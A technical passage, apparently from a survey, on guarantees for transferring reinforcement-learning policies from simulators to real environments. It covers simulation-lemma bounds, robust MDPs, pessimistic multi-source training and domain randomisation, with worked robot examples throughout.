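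The Wasserstein bound is tighter when $Lw$ is smaller than $e/(1-\gamma)$, so it suits frequent small errors better than rare large ones. If the real robot slides ten metres on 1% of steps and otherwise moves as simulated, $w$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.01. With the same $L$ of 5 per metre, the Wasserstein bound is 9.5 and the original lemma's bound is 3.8.

Smoothness also determines how errors grow over a run. For a fixed sequence of actions, Asadi and colleagues show that the Wasserstein error after $n$ steps is at most

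$$w\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}),$$

where $K$ limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. With a one-step error of 2 cm, the limit after 100 steps is 20 cm at $K=0.9$, 2 m at $K=1$ and 52 m at $K=1.05$. Either the simulator's $K$ or the real environment's will do, so a smooth simulator is enough for this result.

The constant $L$ is hard to know. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, study environments in which the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

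$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma K},$$

where $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. This requires $\gamma K<1$. If the reward changes by at most 0.1 per metre and $\gamma=0.95$, the limit on $L$ is 2 at $K=1$ and 8.3 at $K=1.04$. Beyond $K\approx1.053$ the formula gives no limit. A pole balanced on a cart can easily exceed that, because small differences in its angle grow quickly. The value function may still be smooth, but this formula cannot show it.

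An abrupt policy can also make the value function change sharply between nearby states. The bound in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is large if a neural-network policy turns left at one spot and right a centimetre away. Sampling pairs of states in the simulator can show that $L$ is at least 5, but cannot rule out a steeper pair elsewhere. Some bounds, including the one As and colleagues use for safety costs, depend on the Lipschitz constant of the target's value function, which the designer cannot estimate by sampling without target data.

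### Averaging the error over visited states

The bounds so far use the largest error at any state, even one the policy almost never reaches. An exact formula for the difference in value replaces this maximum with an average:

$$V-\hat V=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Big[\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Big]$$

Here $d$ is how often the policy visits each state and action in the target, with later visits discounted. Since values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the loss is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance under $d$. Suppose this distance is 0.5 on a smooth patch of floor and zero everywhere else. The original lemma gives a useless bound of 190. If the policy spends 1% of its discounted time on the patch, the average distance is 0.005 and the bound is 1.9.

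The formula also works with visits in the source instead of the target, but the unknown real value function $V$ must then replace the simulated $\hat V$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* weights errors by target visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses source visits, with a constant twice as large as the one above.

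For zero-shot transfer, source visits are convenient because the designer can count them in the simulator. The designer can also replace the unknown $V$ with its largest possible range, though this loosens the bound somewhat. In the falling-robot example with $e=0.01$, the simulated robot is always upright, so the average error over source visits is 0.01 and the bound is 3.8. The real robot is upright for only 84% of its discounted time, and the simulator is accurate about fallen robots, so the average error over target visits is 0.0084 and the bound is 3.2, which is the true loss. But computing this tighter bound requires knowing how often the real robot falls.

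Averaging the error over another policy's visits, such as those in an old set of recordings, is risky. If the new policy visits some states up to 20 times as often as the old one did, a recorded average error of 0.001 could become 0.02, which allows a loss of 7.6. If the new policy reaches states that are missing from the recordings, the recordings imply no limit on the loss. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* warns that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

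Bozkurt and colleagues use weights to focus their bound on the states where the policy spends most of its time. In their inventory example, stock can range from −500 to 500, where negative numbers are unfilled orders, but the policy soon keeps it between −8 and 2. A bound that allows larger errors at extreme stock levels is much tighter in this range than one that weights all levels equally.

A large mismatch between the simulator and the real environment does not always cause a large loss in performance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the next image badly but gets every policy's value exactly right. So although the bounds can show that transfer is safe, a large mismatch does not show that it will fail.

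### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

All these bounds take the size of the mismatch as given. Without some information about the mismatch, no training method can guarantee good performance. Suppose the earlier robot, which cannot tell the dry corridor (worth 10) from the wet one (worth −1), is about to enter one of two buildings. The dry corridor is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The source data are the same whichever building it enters, so training produces the same policy for both.

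If the policy goes left with probability $q$, its average loss compared with the best choice is $11(1-q)$ in the building where left is dry and $11q$ in the other. The two losses add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. Collecting more source data or using a better algorithm does not help if the data fit both buildings equally well.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) states the general result. If two environments call for opposite actions in the same state, and the right action is better by at least $\delta$ in each, any policy that cannot tell them apart loses at least $\delta/2$ in one of them. This assumes that the policy has only those two options. The detour, worth 6, is a third option, and with it the robot can limit its loss to 4 in both buildings. Han and Feng propose inferring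 the environment from early experience in the target. That can improve later choices, but the robot has to choose its first corridor before it has any evidence.

Both of Han and Feng's environments come from the training distribution, so the problem remains even when the simulator includes the true environment, though the designer can then calculate the loss in advance. Adding source environments is not enough either. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that for any algorithm that pre-trains on several source tasks, there are tasks on which it fails with probability at least one half, even when the source and target tasks share the same hidden dynamics and differ only in what the agent observes.

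Similar dynamics help less than one might expect. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has source data and can also collect samples in the target. Let $H$ be the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent needs on the order of

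$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

target samples, about as many as if it had no source data. This holds even if the total variation distance is as small as $48\varepsilon/H^2$.

Zero-shot transfer uses no target samples, so the theorem implies that, for $e$ up to $1/H^2$, some pair of environments makes any zero-shot method lose at least $eH^2/48$. The simulation lemma for episodes of fixed length gives an upper bound on the loss that is also proportional to $eH^2$. The worst-case loss therefore grows with the square of the task length, although the constants in the two bounds differ widely.

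*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives one such proof, in which the source is identical to the target except at the target's best action in certain states. An agent could learn everything about the other actions from the source and still not know which action to choose. Qu and colleagues avoid this negative result by assuming that wherever the dynamics differ, they differ by at least a known amount. Given that minimum, their algorithm learned from fewer target samples in a grid world than a leading method that used no source data.

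### The usual assumptions and how to check them

The most direct assumption is that the distance between the training and target environments is known. Zhang and colleagues suggest getting it from experts or estimating it from a small amount of target data, but the estimate can require many trials. Measuring a true slip probability of 3% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1,100 trials, and that covers only one action in one state. Bounding the distance over all states requires data from every state or a reason to think that they behave alike. Zhou and colleagues note that in continuous state spaces, a model learned from data may not approach the truth in total variation, although it does in Wasserstein distance under mild conditions. The fallback is to assume the maximum total variation distance of 1, which needs no check but may guarantee no more than the first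 step's reward.

Many methods assume instead that the target belongs to a simulator family, meaning that some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the target. The designer can test this by fitting the parameters to recordings from the real machine. If no setting matches the recordings within measurement error, the assumption is false. A good match is weaker evidence, because it covers only the motions in the recordings. The simulated fish without vortex shedding could match gentle swimming and still be wrong about rapid oscillation.

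Guarantees that hold for most environments usually assume that the target and test environments come from the same distribution. One target is rarely enough to check this, but if a robot will work in many buildings, a sample of them can be compared with the simulated ones. If the floors in five of ten real buildings are more slippery than any of 1,000 simulated floors, the distributions clearly differ. If all ten are within the simulated range, up to 26% of real floors could still be outside it, at 95% confidence. The 26% figure holds only if the ten buildings are a random sample of those where the robot will work, which is unlikely if the designer picked the nearest ones.

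Smoothness lets a designer extend results from the tested cases to those in between. If the value changes by at most 2 for each 0.1 change in friction, and tests are spaced 0.1 apart, the value at any point between two tests is within 1 of the value at the nearest test. Finer tests can refute this assumption by finding a sudden drop, such as the point where a wheel loses its grip, but no finite number of tests can prove it. Smoothness must also be combined with one of the other assumptions, since a smooth target can still be very different from the source.

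## Planning for the worst environment in a set

A limit on the distance between source and target bounds how much value a finished policy could lose. Robust planning uses the same limit earlier, to choose the policy with the highest value in the worst environment that the limit allows. Efficient algorithms for small problems date from 2005, and Zhang and colleagues extend them to several sources at once. The guarantee holds if the target is within the limit, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

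### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities can be anything in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

If the target is in the set, the policy's value there cannot be lower than its robust value.

The usual set contains every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the source's. In the two-route example, the source has a slip probability of 0.01. If the designer is sure that the detour is dry, only the short route is uncertain. The detour is then worth 6 in every environment in the set, and the choice of route depends on the radius, measured here in total variation distance.

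| Radius | Highest slip probability | Guaranteed value of short route | Robot's choice | Value if $p=0.01$ | Value if $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 8.9 | Short route | 8.9 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 6.7 | Short route | 8.9 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.1 | Detour | 6 | 6 |

With a radius of 0.02, the planner keeps the short route and guarantees a return of at least 6.7 in every environment in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover the floor with $p=0.10$, which is outside the set. With a radius of 0.10, the planner takes the detour, which returns 2.9 less than the short route if the slip probability is actually 0.01. The planner switches to the detour at a radius of about 0.026.

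Planning for the wide set makes the robot take the detour, giving up 2.9 on a good floor to avoid losing 7 on a bad one. If these were the only two possible floors, the detour would be better on average only if the bad floor had a probability above 29%. Robust planning doesn't need such probabilities, but it also ignores them when they are known, which can lead to a worse average result.

The result also depends on which actions the radius applies to. If the designer also gives the detour a radius of 0.10, its worst case includes a 10% chance of slipping, and its worst-case value is −4.6. The short route's is −2.1, so the robot takes the short route. The wider set leads to the less cautious route because the designer left out of the model the fact that the detour is dry.

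### The robust Bellman update

Ordinary planning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. It improves the table by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version uses the worst next-state probabilities in the set:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

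*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the first efficient versions of this step.

The minimum is easy to compute with total variation distance. The planner takes probability equal to the radius from the best next states and moves it to the worst state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 20 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1, and the worst state is worth 0. The expected next value is 19. At radius 0.1, the planner moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 20 to the state worth 0, which lowers the expected value to 17.

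The update is a contraction: each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. Repeating it therefore converges to the same answer from any starting table. At $\gamma=0.95$, 90 rounds reduce the error to at most a hundredth of its original size.

For the robot that earns 1 per step until it falls, robust planning gives a higher guarantee than the bounds in the previous section because it computes the worst case for this particular task. Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.01 per step in the source, and the radius is 0.02. In the worst case it falls with probability 0.03, so its robust value satisfies $V=1+0.95\times0.97\,V$, which gives 12.7. Subtracting the simulation lemma's limit from its source value of 16.8 would guarantee only 9.2, and subtracting Lobel and Parr's tighter limit would guarantee 11.3. Robust planning can also compare policies by their worst-case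 values.

For safety costs the minimum becomes a maximum, and robust constrained MDPs combine the two.

### Why the worst case is independent at each state and action

The update chooses the worst probabilities separately for every action in every state. This is correct only if the uncertainty set allows all those choices at once. Researchers call such a set (s,a)-rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, whose width does not restrict its height.

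Without some structure of this kind, the problem becomes much harder. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy's value depends on products of transition probabilities from different states. Finding the worst environment in a general set is therefore not a standard convex problem. But a Bellman update at one state uses only the probabilities of leaving that state. With independent sets, a task with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400 small minimisations per round, each no harder than the one above.

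The drawback is that the planner may prepare for an environment that cannot exist. Suppose a leak has wetted one of two smooth patches on the short route, and nobody knows which. The robot slips on the wet patch with probability 3% and never on the dry one. Whichever patch is wet, the route is worth 6.7 and beats the detour. But if the set lets each patch be wet or dry independently of the other, it also includes the case where both are wet. The chance of slipping is then 5.9% and the route's worst value is 3.5, so the robot takes the detour unnecessarily. The error grows on a longer route, because the set allows every patch to be at its worst at once.

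Some sets avoid part of this problem. Grand-Clément discusses one known as "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many states can depart from the source model. This set would suit the leak, but the simple update above doesn't apply to it.

Another option is to keep states independent but link the actions within each state, which gives an s-rectangular set. Suppose the detour is closed and the robot knows that exactly one of the two smooth corridors, worth 10 when dry and −1 when wet, is dry. With independent actions, the worst case makes both wet, so the guaranteed value is −1. With linked actions, a robot that picks a corridor at random is guaranteed 4.5 on average, while one that always picks the same corridor is still guaranteed only −1. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that policies without randomness are not enough in general for s-rectangular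 sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* shows how to reduce the harder update for many such sets to a small number of simpler projection problems.

Grand-Clément relates both cases to games between the agent and an opponent who controls the environment. Randomising can help the agent if both players choose at the same moment, but not if the opponent sees the action before choosing the probabilities.

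It may also matter whether the opponent fixes one unknown environment at the outset or varies it within the set during the run. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that these can be different problems. For discounted reward and (s,a)-rectangular sets, however, a policy without memory has the same worst value in both cases. The guarantee of 12.7 for the walking robot therefore still holds if the floor gets wetter and drier during the run, as long as the chance of falling never exceeds 0.03.

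### What pessimism can cost

Zhang and colleagues start from an argument that does not depend on robust MDPs. A designer without target data has to maximise a substitute for the target value, which they call a proxy. Domain randomisation uses the average value over many simulators, which can exceed the value in the target. Zhang and colleagues instead require a pessimistic proxy $f$, with $f(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $V(\pi)$ is the target value.

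Let $\pi_f$ be the policy that maximises $f$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the target. The loss from deploying $\pi_f$ splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_f)&=\big[V(\pi^*)-f(\pi^*)\big]+\big[f(\pi^*)-f(\pi_f)\big]+\big[f(\pi_f)-V(\pi_f)\big]\\&\le V(\pi^*)-f(\pi^*)\end{aligned}$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive because $\pi_f$ maximises $f$, and the last cannot be positive because $f$ never exceeds $V$. So the loss is at most the amount by which $f$ underestimates the value of the best policy. Zhang and colleagues state the bound using the largest underestimate over all policies, but their proof gives this stronger version. Underestimating the value of bad policies, by any amount, therefore does not weaken the bound.

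The limit may be far above the actual loss. At radius 0.10 and a real slip probability of 0.01, the short route has a value of −2.1 under the proxy and 8.9 in the real environment. The lemma gives a limit of 11 on the loss, while the actual loss is 2.9.

The lemma also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss than ordinary training. If the source and target are at most $R$ apart, the target and the worst environment in the set can be $2R$ apart. By the simulation lemma, the pessimism is then at most $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 7.6 at $R=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$. This equals the previous section's limit on the loss of a policy trained ordinarily in the source. The robust policy does have the best guaranteed minimum, which may well be what matters for a robot that can break something, but a better minimum doesn't imply that the policy is closer to the best possible one.

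### Several sources: the average and the maximum

Suppose the designer has several simulators and knows that each is within a distance $\Gamma$ of the target. Each simulator then has its own uncertainty set containing the target, and its own robust update $T_k$. Zhang and colleagues combine the $K$ updates in two ways:

$$T_{\text{avg}}Q=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_kQ,\qquad T_{\text{max}}Q=\max_{k}\,T_kQ$$

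Both combine the updates separately for each state and action. Both are contractions, so applying either one repeatedly converges to a single table. Choosing the highest-valued action in that table for each state gives the policy that maximises the corresponding proxy.

Both proxies never exceed the target value, for the same reason. The target is in every set, so no simulator's worst case can be better than the target. Each $T_kQ$ is therefore at most what an ordinary update in the target would give, and so are the average and the maximum of the $T_kQ$. If the proxy and target updates start from the same table, this order holds in every later round, because lower values for the next states cannot raise the result.

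The robot's short route shows how the two differ. Suppose the real slip probability is 0.03, which makes the short route worth 6.7, and $\Gamma$ is 0.02. The detour is still certain to be worth 6.

| Simulator | Its slip probability | Highest in its set | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.3 |

With A and B alone, the average is 6.15 and the robot correctly takes the short route. Adding C lowers the average to 4.9, so the robot switches to the detour and loses 0.7. This is negative transfer, where adding a dissimilar source makes the transferred policy worse. The maximum is 6.7 with or without C.

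In general, the maximum guarantees at least as much as the average or any single simulator. It can also use different simulators in different places, such as A's guarantee in one corridor and C's in another. Planning over the intersection of all the sets gives an even better guarantee, since the target must lie in every set. Zhang and colleagues do not use the intersection because the simulators would have to share their models.

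Zhang and colleagues prove that, for total variation and Wasserstein distance, averaging the simulators' worst cases gives a guarantee at least as high as averaging their transition probabilities first and building a single set around the result. If each simulator's worst case is within $\Gamma$ of that simulator, the average of the worst cases is within $\Gamma$ of the average model. The single set therefore contains that average, and may also contain a worse model.

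They also describe the maximum as giving more weight to simulators that resemble the target, which is not quite right when all the simulators share a radius. In the table, the maximum relies on A, the most optimistic simulator, although B is closer to the target. This is harmless if the radius is valid, but an error in the radius affects the maximum more than the average, because one wrong limit can be enough to invalidate the maximum. If the real slip probability is 0.04, the radius is wrong for A and right for B and C. The maximum still gives a lower bound of 6.7, and the robot takes a route worth 5.6. The average, 4.9, is still a valid lower bound and leads the robot to take the detour.

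A common radius also has to cover the most distant simulator. If two simulators are within 0.02 of the target and a third is 0.3 away, all three sets need a radius of 0.3, so the third simulator weakens the guarantee even under the maximum. Zhang and colleagues note that their method can be extended to use a separate radius for each source. This solves the problem if the designer knows which simulator is poor.

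Finally, taking the maximum preserves the guarantee but can lower the actual reward. Suppose one simulator gives guaranteed values of 5.5 for the short route and 5 for a detour that is now uncertain, and their real values are 6.7 and 6. The robot takes the short route. A second simulator gives guaranteed values of 5.4 and 5.8. The higher values for each route are then 5.5 and 5.8, so the robot switches to the detour. The guaranteed value rises from 5.5 to 5.8, but the actual value drops from 6.7 to 6. Zhang and colleagues write that a higher proxy value "directly translates into better performance", but their lemma proves only that the upper bound on the loss gets smaller.

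### Training across separate simulators

Zhang and colleagues designed the algorithm for simulators or fleets with different owners, who do not want to share data. Their example is a ride-hailing company preparing to enter a new city, where each vehicle is a source. Each source keeps its own table $Q_k$ and trains as follows:

1. The source estimates its robust update from its own data and moves its table a small step $\lambda$ towards the result: $Q_k\leftarrow(1-\lambda)Q_k+\lambda\hat T_kQ_k$.
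2. After every $E$ such steps, all sources send their tables to a central server.
3. The server takes the average or the maximum of each entry and sends the combined table back to every source.

A source can often estimate its update from a single observed transition. For sets based on certain norms, including total variation, the worst-case expected value equals the ordinary expected value minus a penalty that depends only on the current table of values. The source observes one next state, looks up its value and subtracts the penalty. The penalty is exact when the radius is small enough that the worst-case probabilities are still valid. For total variation with a larger radius, the penalty overstates the loss, so the estimate stays pessimistic.

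After $T$ steps, the expected error of the averaged algorithm is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{TK}+\frac{(E-1)\Gamma}{T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. More sources speed up learning, and less frequent exchange slows it down. This result limits the error in the average table over many training runs. For a single run with sampled transitions, a further theorem gives an error that falls only with $1/\sqrt{TK}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps or sources.

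### Correcting the bias of a maximum

Sampling error biases the maximum of several estimates upward, although it causes no lasting bias in their average. Suppose two sources both have a true worst-case value of 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 6 three times out of four, so its average is 5.5. Simulation optimisation bias is the same effect, since choosing the highest score favours overestimates as well as quality. The bias is more serious here because a proxy that is too high may exceed the target value, and then the guarantee fails.

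Averaging more samples per source before taking the maximum reduces the bias without removing it. With two samples each, the expected maximum is 5.375. Zhang and colleagues remove the rest with a multi-level Monte Carlo method, which uses a random number of samples:

1. Draw a whole number $N$ from 0 upwards, with probability $p_N=\Psi(1-\Psi)^N$, where $\Psi$ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. Take $2^{N+1}$ samples from each source and split them into two halves.
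3. Average each source's samples over all of them and over each half, and take the maximum over sources each time.
4. Subtract the mean of the two half-sample maxima from the full-sample maximum. Call the difference $\Delta$.
5. Return the maximum based on one sample per source, plus $\Delta/p_N$.

Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum with $2^n$ samples per source. For a given $N=n$, the expected value of $\Delta$ is $m_{n+1}-m_n$. Dividing by $p_N$ cancels the chance of having drawn that $N$, so the expected result is

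$$m_0+(m_1-m_0)+(m_2-m_1)+\dots$$

All the terms cancel except the limit, which is the maximum of the true values. In the example, the sum starts at 5.5, drops to 5.375 and approaches 5. The formula in the paper's appendix takes the maximum over individual samples as well as over sources. Taken literally, it would approach 6, the highest value any sample can take, so the averages in step 3 are necessary.

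The correction increases the number of samples needed for training. At $\Psi=0.75$, each source takes an average of three samples per update, compared with one without the correction. At $\Psi=0.5$ or below, the average is infinite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest capping $N$, which leaves a small bias that the designer can control. In a test on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they report that the proxy stayed below the target value despite such a bias.

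### How the methods did in tests

The main experiment uses a recycling robot that collects cans. Its battery is high or low, and in each state it can search for a can or wait for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward, a failed one drains the battery and brings a large penalty, and waiting earns a small reward. A search succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in the seven simulators, but 0.1 in the target. The radius is 0.8, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

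Policies trained without pessimism searched at both battery levels, while the pessimistic ones tended to wait. Zhang and colleagues report a 195% improvement in the target, which is about three times the baselines' value. They also measured each policy's worst value when the target itself could shift by up to a given radius:

| Training method | Target shifts by up to 0.01 | Target shifts by up to 0.1 |
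|---|---|---|
| Averaged update | 134.45 | 55.17 |
| Maximum update | 134.45 | 55.17 |
| Two non-robust baselines | 53.49 | 47.58 |
| Robust training against disturbed actions | 61.06 | 49.58 |
| An earlier distributionally robust method | 53.86 | 50.70 |
| Ordinary training in the target | 148.30 | 67.84 |

The pessimistic policies came within 10% of a policy trained in the target environment when the shift was small. But the test suits them unusually well, because the simulators are wrong by up to 0.8, the set's radius is exactly 0.8, and the error is in the direction that favors caution. A simple rule of always waiting would also have avoided the penalties. The comparison with the earlier distributionally robust method is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the radius that method used.

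A similar test on allocating jobs in a computer cluster gave a 183% improvement, again with a radius equal to the largest gap. In both tests, the averaged and maximum updates scored exactly the same. In a vehicle-routing task, both updates shortened the average route to 4.01, from 4.53 with non-robust domain randomisation.

The evidence on negative transfer comes mainly from FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player crosses ice to a goal while avoiding holes. Zhang and colleagues built three sources at total variation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the target, the last deliberately bad. The maximum update produced more reward than the averaged one, as the theory suggests. They saw the same pattern in CartPole with altered pole lengths and in a version of the recycling robot with one misleading source. They ran each FrozenLake policy for only ten episodes on each of ten random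 seeds, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

All these tasks are small. Zhang and colleagues say that their updates can be combined with neural networks or other approximations, and they cite robust algorithms that already work this way. But their proofs cover tables with one entry per state and action, and their experiments do not include a physical robot.

### Choosing the radius

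Everything so far assumes a valid radius. Zhang and colleagues argue that any guarantee needs some such information, and that even the fallback radius of 1 helps prevent large drops in performance.

Planning for the worst environment does not always produce a cautious policy. At radius 1, the set includes an environment that sends the robot to the worst state after any action. Since every action then has the same future, the planner picks the one with the highest immediate reward. If stepping onto a ledge gives a reward of 0.2 now and leads to a fall, and stepping back gives 0.1, the planner steps onto the ledge. The resulting policy is short-sighted and avoids a disaster only if the penalty arrives together with the action that causes it.

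Guarantees become weak well before that point, because the worst case applies at every step. The walking robot can earn at most 20 at $\gamma=0.95$. If it never falls in the source, its guaranteed value is 6.9 at a radius of 0.1 and 1.2 at a radius of 0.8. In a long task, even a modest radius may leave little basis for choosing one policy over another.

Zhang and colleagues accept that an inaccurate radius can produce a policy that performs worse than one trained with domain randomisation. They argue that in high-stakes uses a dependable minimum is worth some lost reward. This is reasonable if the radius is too large, but a radius that is too small also removes the minimum, and nothing in the source data would reveal the mistake.

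A designer can at least find out how much the choice of radius matters by planning at several radii and noting where the policy changes. The robot's policy changes only at a radius of 0.026, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the true distance is 0.04 or 0.10. The designer can then ask whether the real floor's slip probability could be above 0.036, which is a more specific question than how good the simulator is.

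### Narrowing the set with side information

If the simulator is far from the target, any set centred on the simulator has to be wide to include the target. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead centres the set on an estimate of the target. This method needs a small amount of recorded target data, so the transfer is not strictly zero-shot, but the policy still never trains by acting in the target.

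The estimate is the set of transition probabilities that best explains the recordings while respecting what the designer already knows about source and target. This side information can take several forms:

- a limit on the distance between the two sets of probabilities
- a limit on how many times more likely any next state is in the target
- a limit on the difference in some average, such as speed or energy loss
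- a list of physical parameters that are the same in both

Suppose 400 recorded trips over the real floor include four slips. Then, with 95% confidence, the slip probability is below about 0.023 and the short route is worth at least about 7.5. The robot can therefore take the short route even if the designer's only prior limit was the radius of 0.10 that forced the detour.

For the last form of side information, Awad and colleagues prove that a set with radius proportional to $\sqrt{d_0/n}$ is large enough to include the target with a chosen probability, where $n$ is the number of target samples for each action in each state and $d_0$ is the number of parameters that may differ. Reducing the unknown parameters from four to two shrinks the radius by 29%. Halving the radius through data alone takes four times as many samples.

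They also bound the loss when the deployed policy faces a set of the same radius around the true target. If the estimated probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$ in total variation, the policy's worst value is within

$$\frac{4\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best achievable. At $\gamma=0.95$ this is $1600\delta$. Since no value exceeds 20, the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.0125 for every action in every state. A few recordings of normal operation will not achieve that.

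In CartPole, side information clearly improved the policies over target data alone, and a wide set centred on the source did poorly. Awad and colleagues report similar trends in five other simulated tasks. But the tests took the side information from the true target. The distance limits were the exact distances, and the best-performing variant capped each next-state probability using the true ratio between target and source. A designer who knew those ratios would already know the target's dynamics. The experiments show how much accurate side information helps, but not how well the method works with the rough limits an engineer could supply.

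## Training on randomised simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy in environments drawn at random from a set and maximises its average value, rather than planning for the worst environment in the set. It is the most widely used method of sim-to-real transfer in robotics, partly because it needs only a simulator with adjustable settings and an ordinary training algorithm. The value the policy can lose is also limited, provided that the real environment is among those used in training.

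### The algorithm and current practice

The designer lists the simulator parameters $\xi$ that are uncertain, such as friction and mass, and chooses a distribution $\nu$ over them. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw $\xi$ from $\nu$ and set the simulator accordingly.
2. Run the current policy for one episode.
3. Adjust the policy to increase its reward, usually after many such episodes in parallel.

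The aim is the policy with the highest average value:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{\xi}\right]$$

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, credit Tobin and colleagues (2017) with popularising the method for vision and Peng and colleagues (2018) with popularising it for dynamics. A year before Tobin's paper, Sadeghi and Levine trained a controller for a small drone entirely on synthetic images rendered with heavily randomised settings.

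Simulator parameters are often randomised over wide ranges. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws static friction between 0.3 and 1.6, pushes the robot every two to three seconds and delays motor commands by up to 10 milliseconds. The baseline in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varies friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40%.

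How the simulator draws the values also matters. Isaac Lab, a common robot simulator, draws static and dynamic friction independently, then lowers the dynamic value if it exceeds the static one. If both have the same range, half of all draws end up with equal static and dynamic friction. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses Isaac Lab but draws dynamic friction first and then a static value above it.

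In the two-route example, suppose the designer draws the slip probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 0.06. The short route is then worth 6.7 on average and the detour 6, so the trained policy takes the short route, even though the detour is better in about 39% of the simulators. If the target has $p=0.06$, the short route is worth only 3.4, and the robot slips three times as often as the owner's 2% limit allows. If the range were 0 to 0.08, the short route would average 5.6 and the trained policy would take the detour. The route therefore depends on the designer's choice of range, though neither range is an estimate of which values are likely on the real floor.

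Randomisation usually makes policies less fragile. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated drone to balance a pole, either with fixed physics or with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics, the policy trained on fixed physics averaged a reward of 440, while the policy trained on randomised physics averaged 643. The randomised policy had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428. This test shows robustness to variation in the simulator, but it does not show transfer to a real drone. Muratore and colleagues' trials with the ball and the pole did show transfer to real machines.

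### Why the policy needs memory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set of $M$ environments with the same states, actions and rewards, one of which is the real environment. Each episode runs in one environment, chosen with equal probability and fixed for all $H$ steps, and the agent does not observe which one it is. This model is a latent MDP, which has the same structure as Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP except that the designer sets the probabilities.

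The best policy may again need memory, which helps more in longer episodes. Suppose an episode consists of 100 trips in the building with two smooth corridors, and the reward for each trip is 10 through the dry corridor, −1 through the wet one and 6 by the detour. A policy without memory does best on average by always taking the detour, which gives 4 less per trip than the dry corridor, or 400 less in total. A policy with memory can try the left corridor once and then use whichever corridor is dry, so it gets at most 11 less than it would by always using the dry corridor, however many trips follow.

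Training on many buildings rewards this behaviour without explicit programming. In practice the memory is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues argue that the policy needs randomisation to be trained in different environments and memory to identify which one it is in.

Memory helps only if the robot can recover from its early mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that in every environment, with the right actions, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. A robot that can stand up after a fall may satisfy this assumption, but one that breaks does not.

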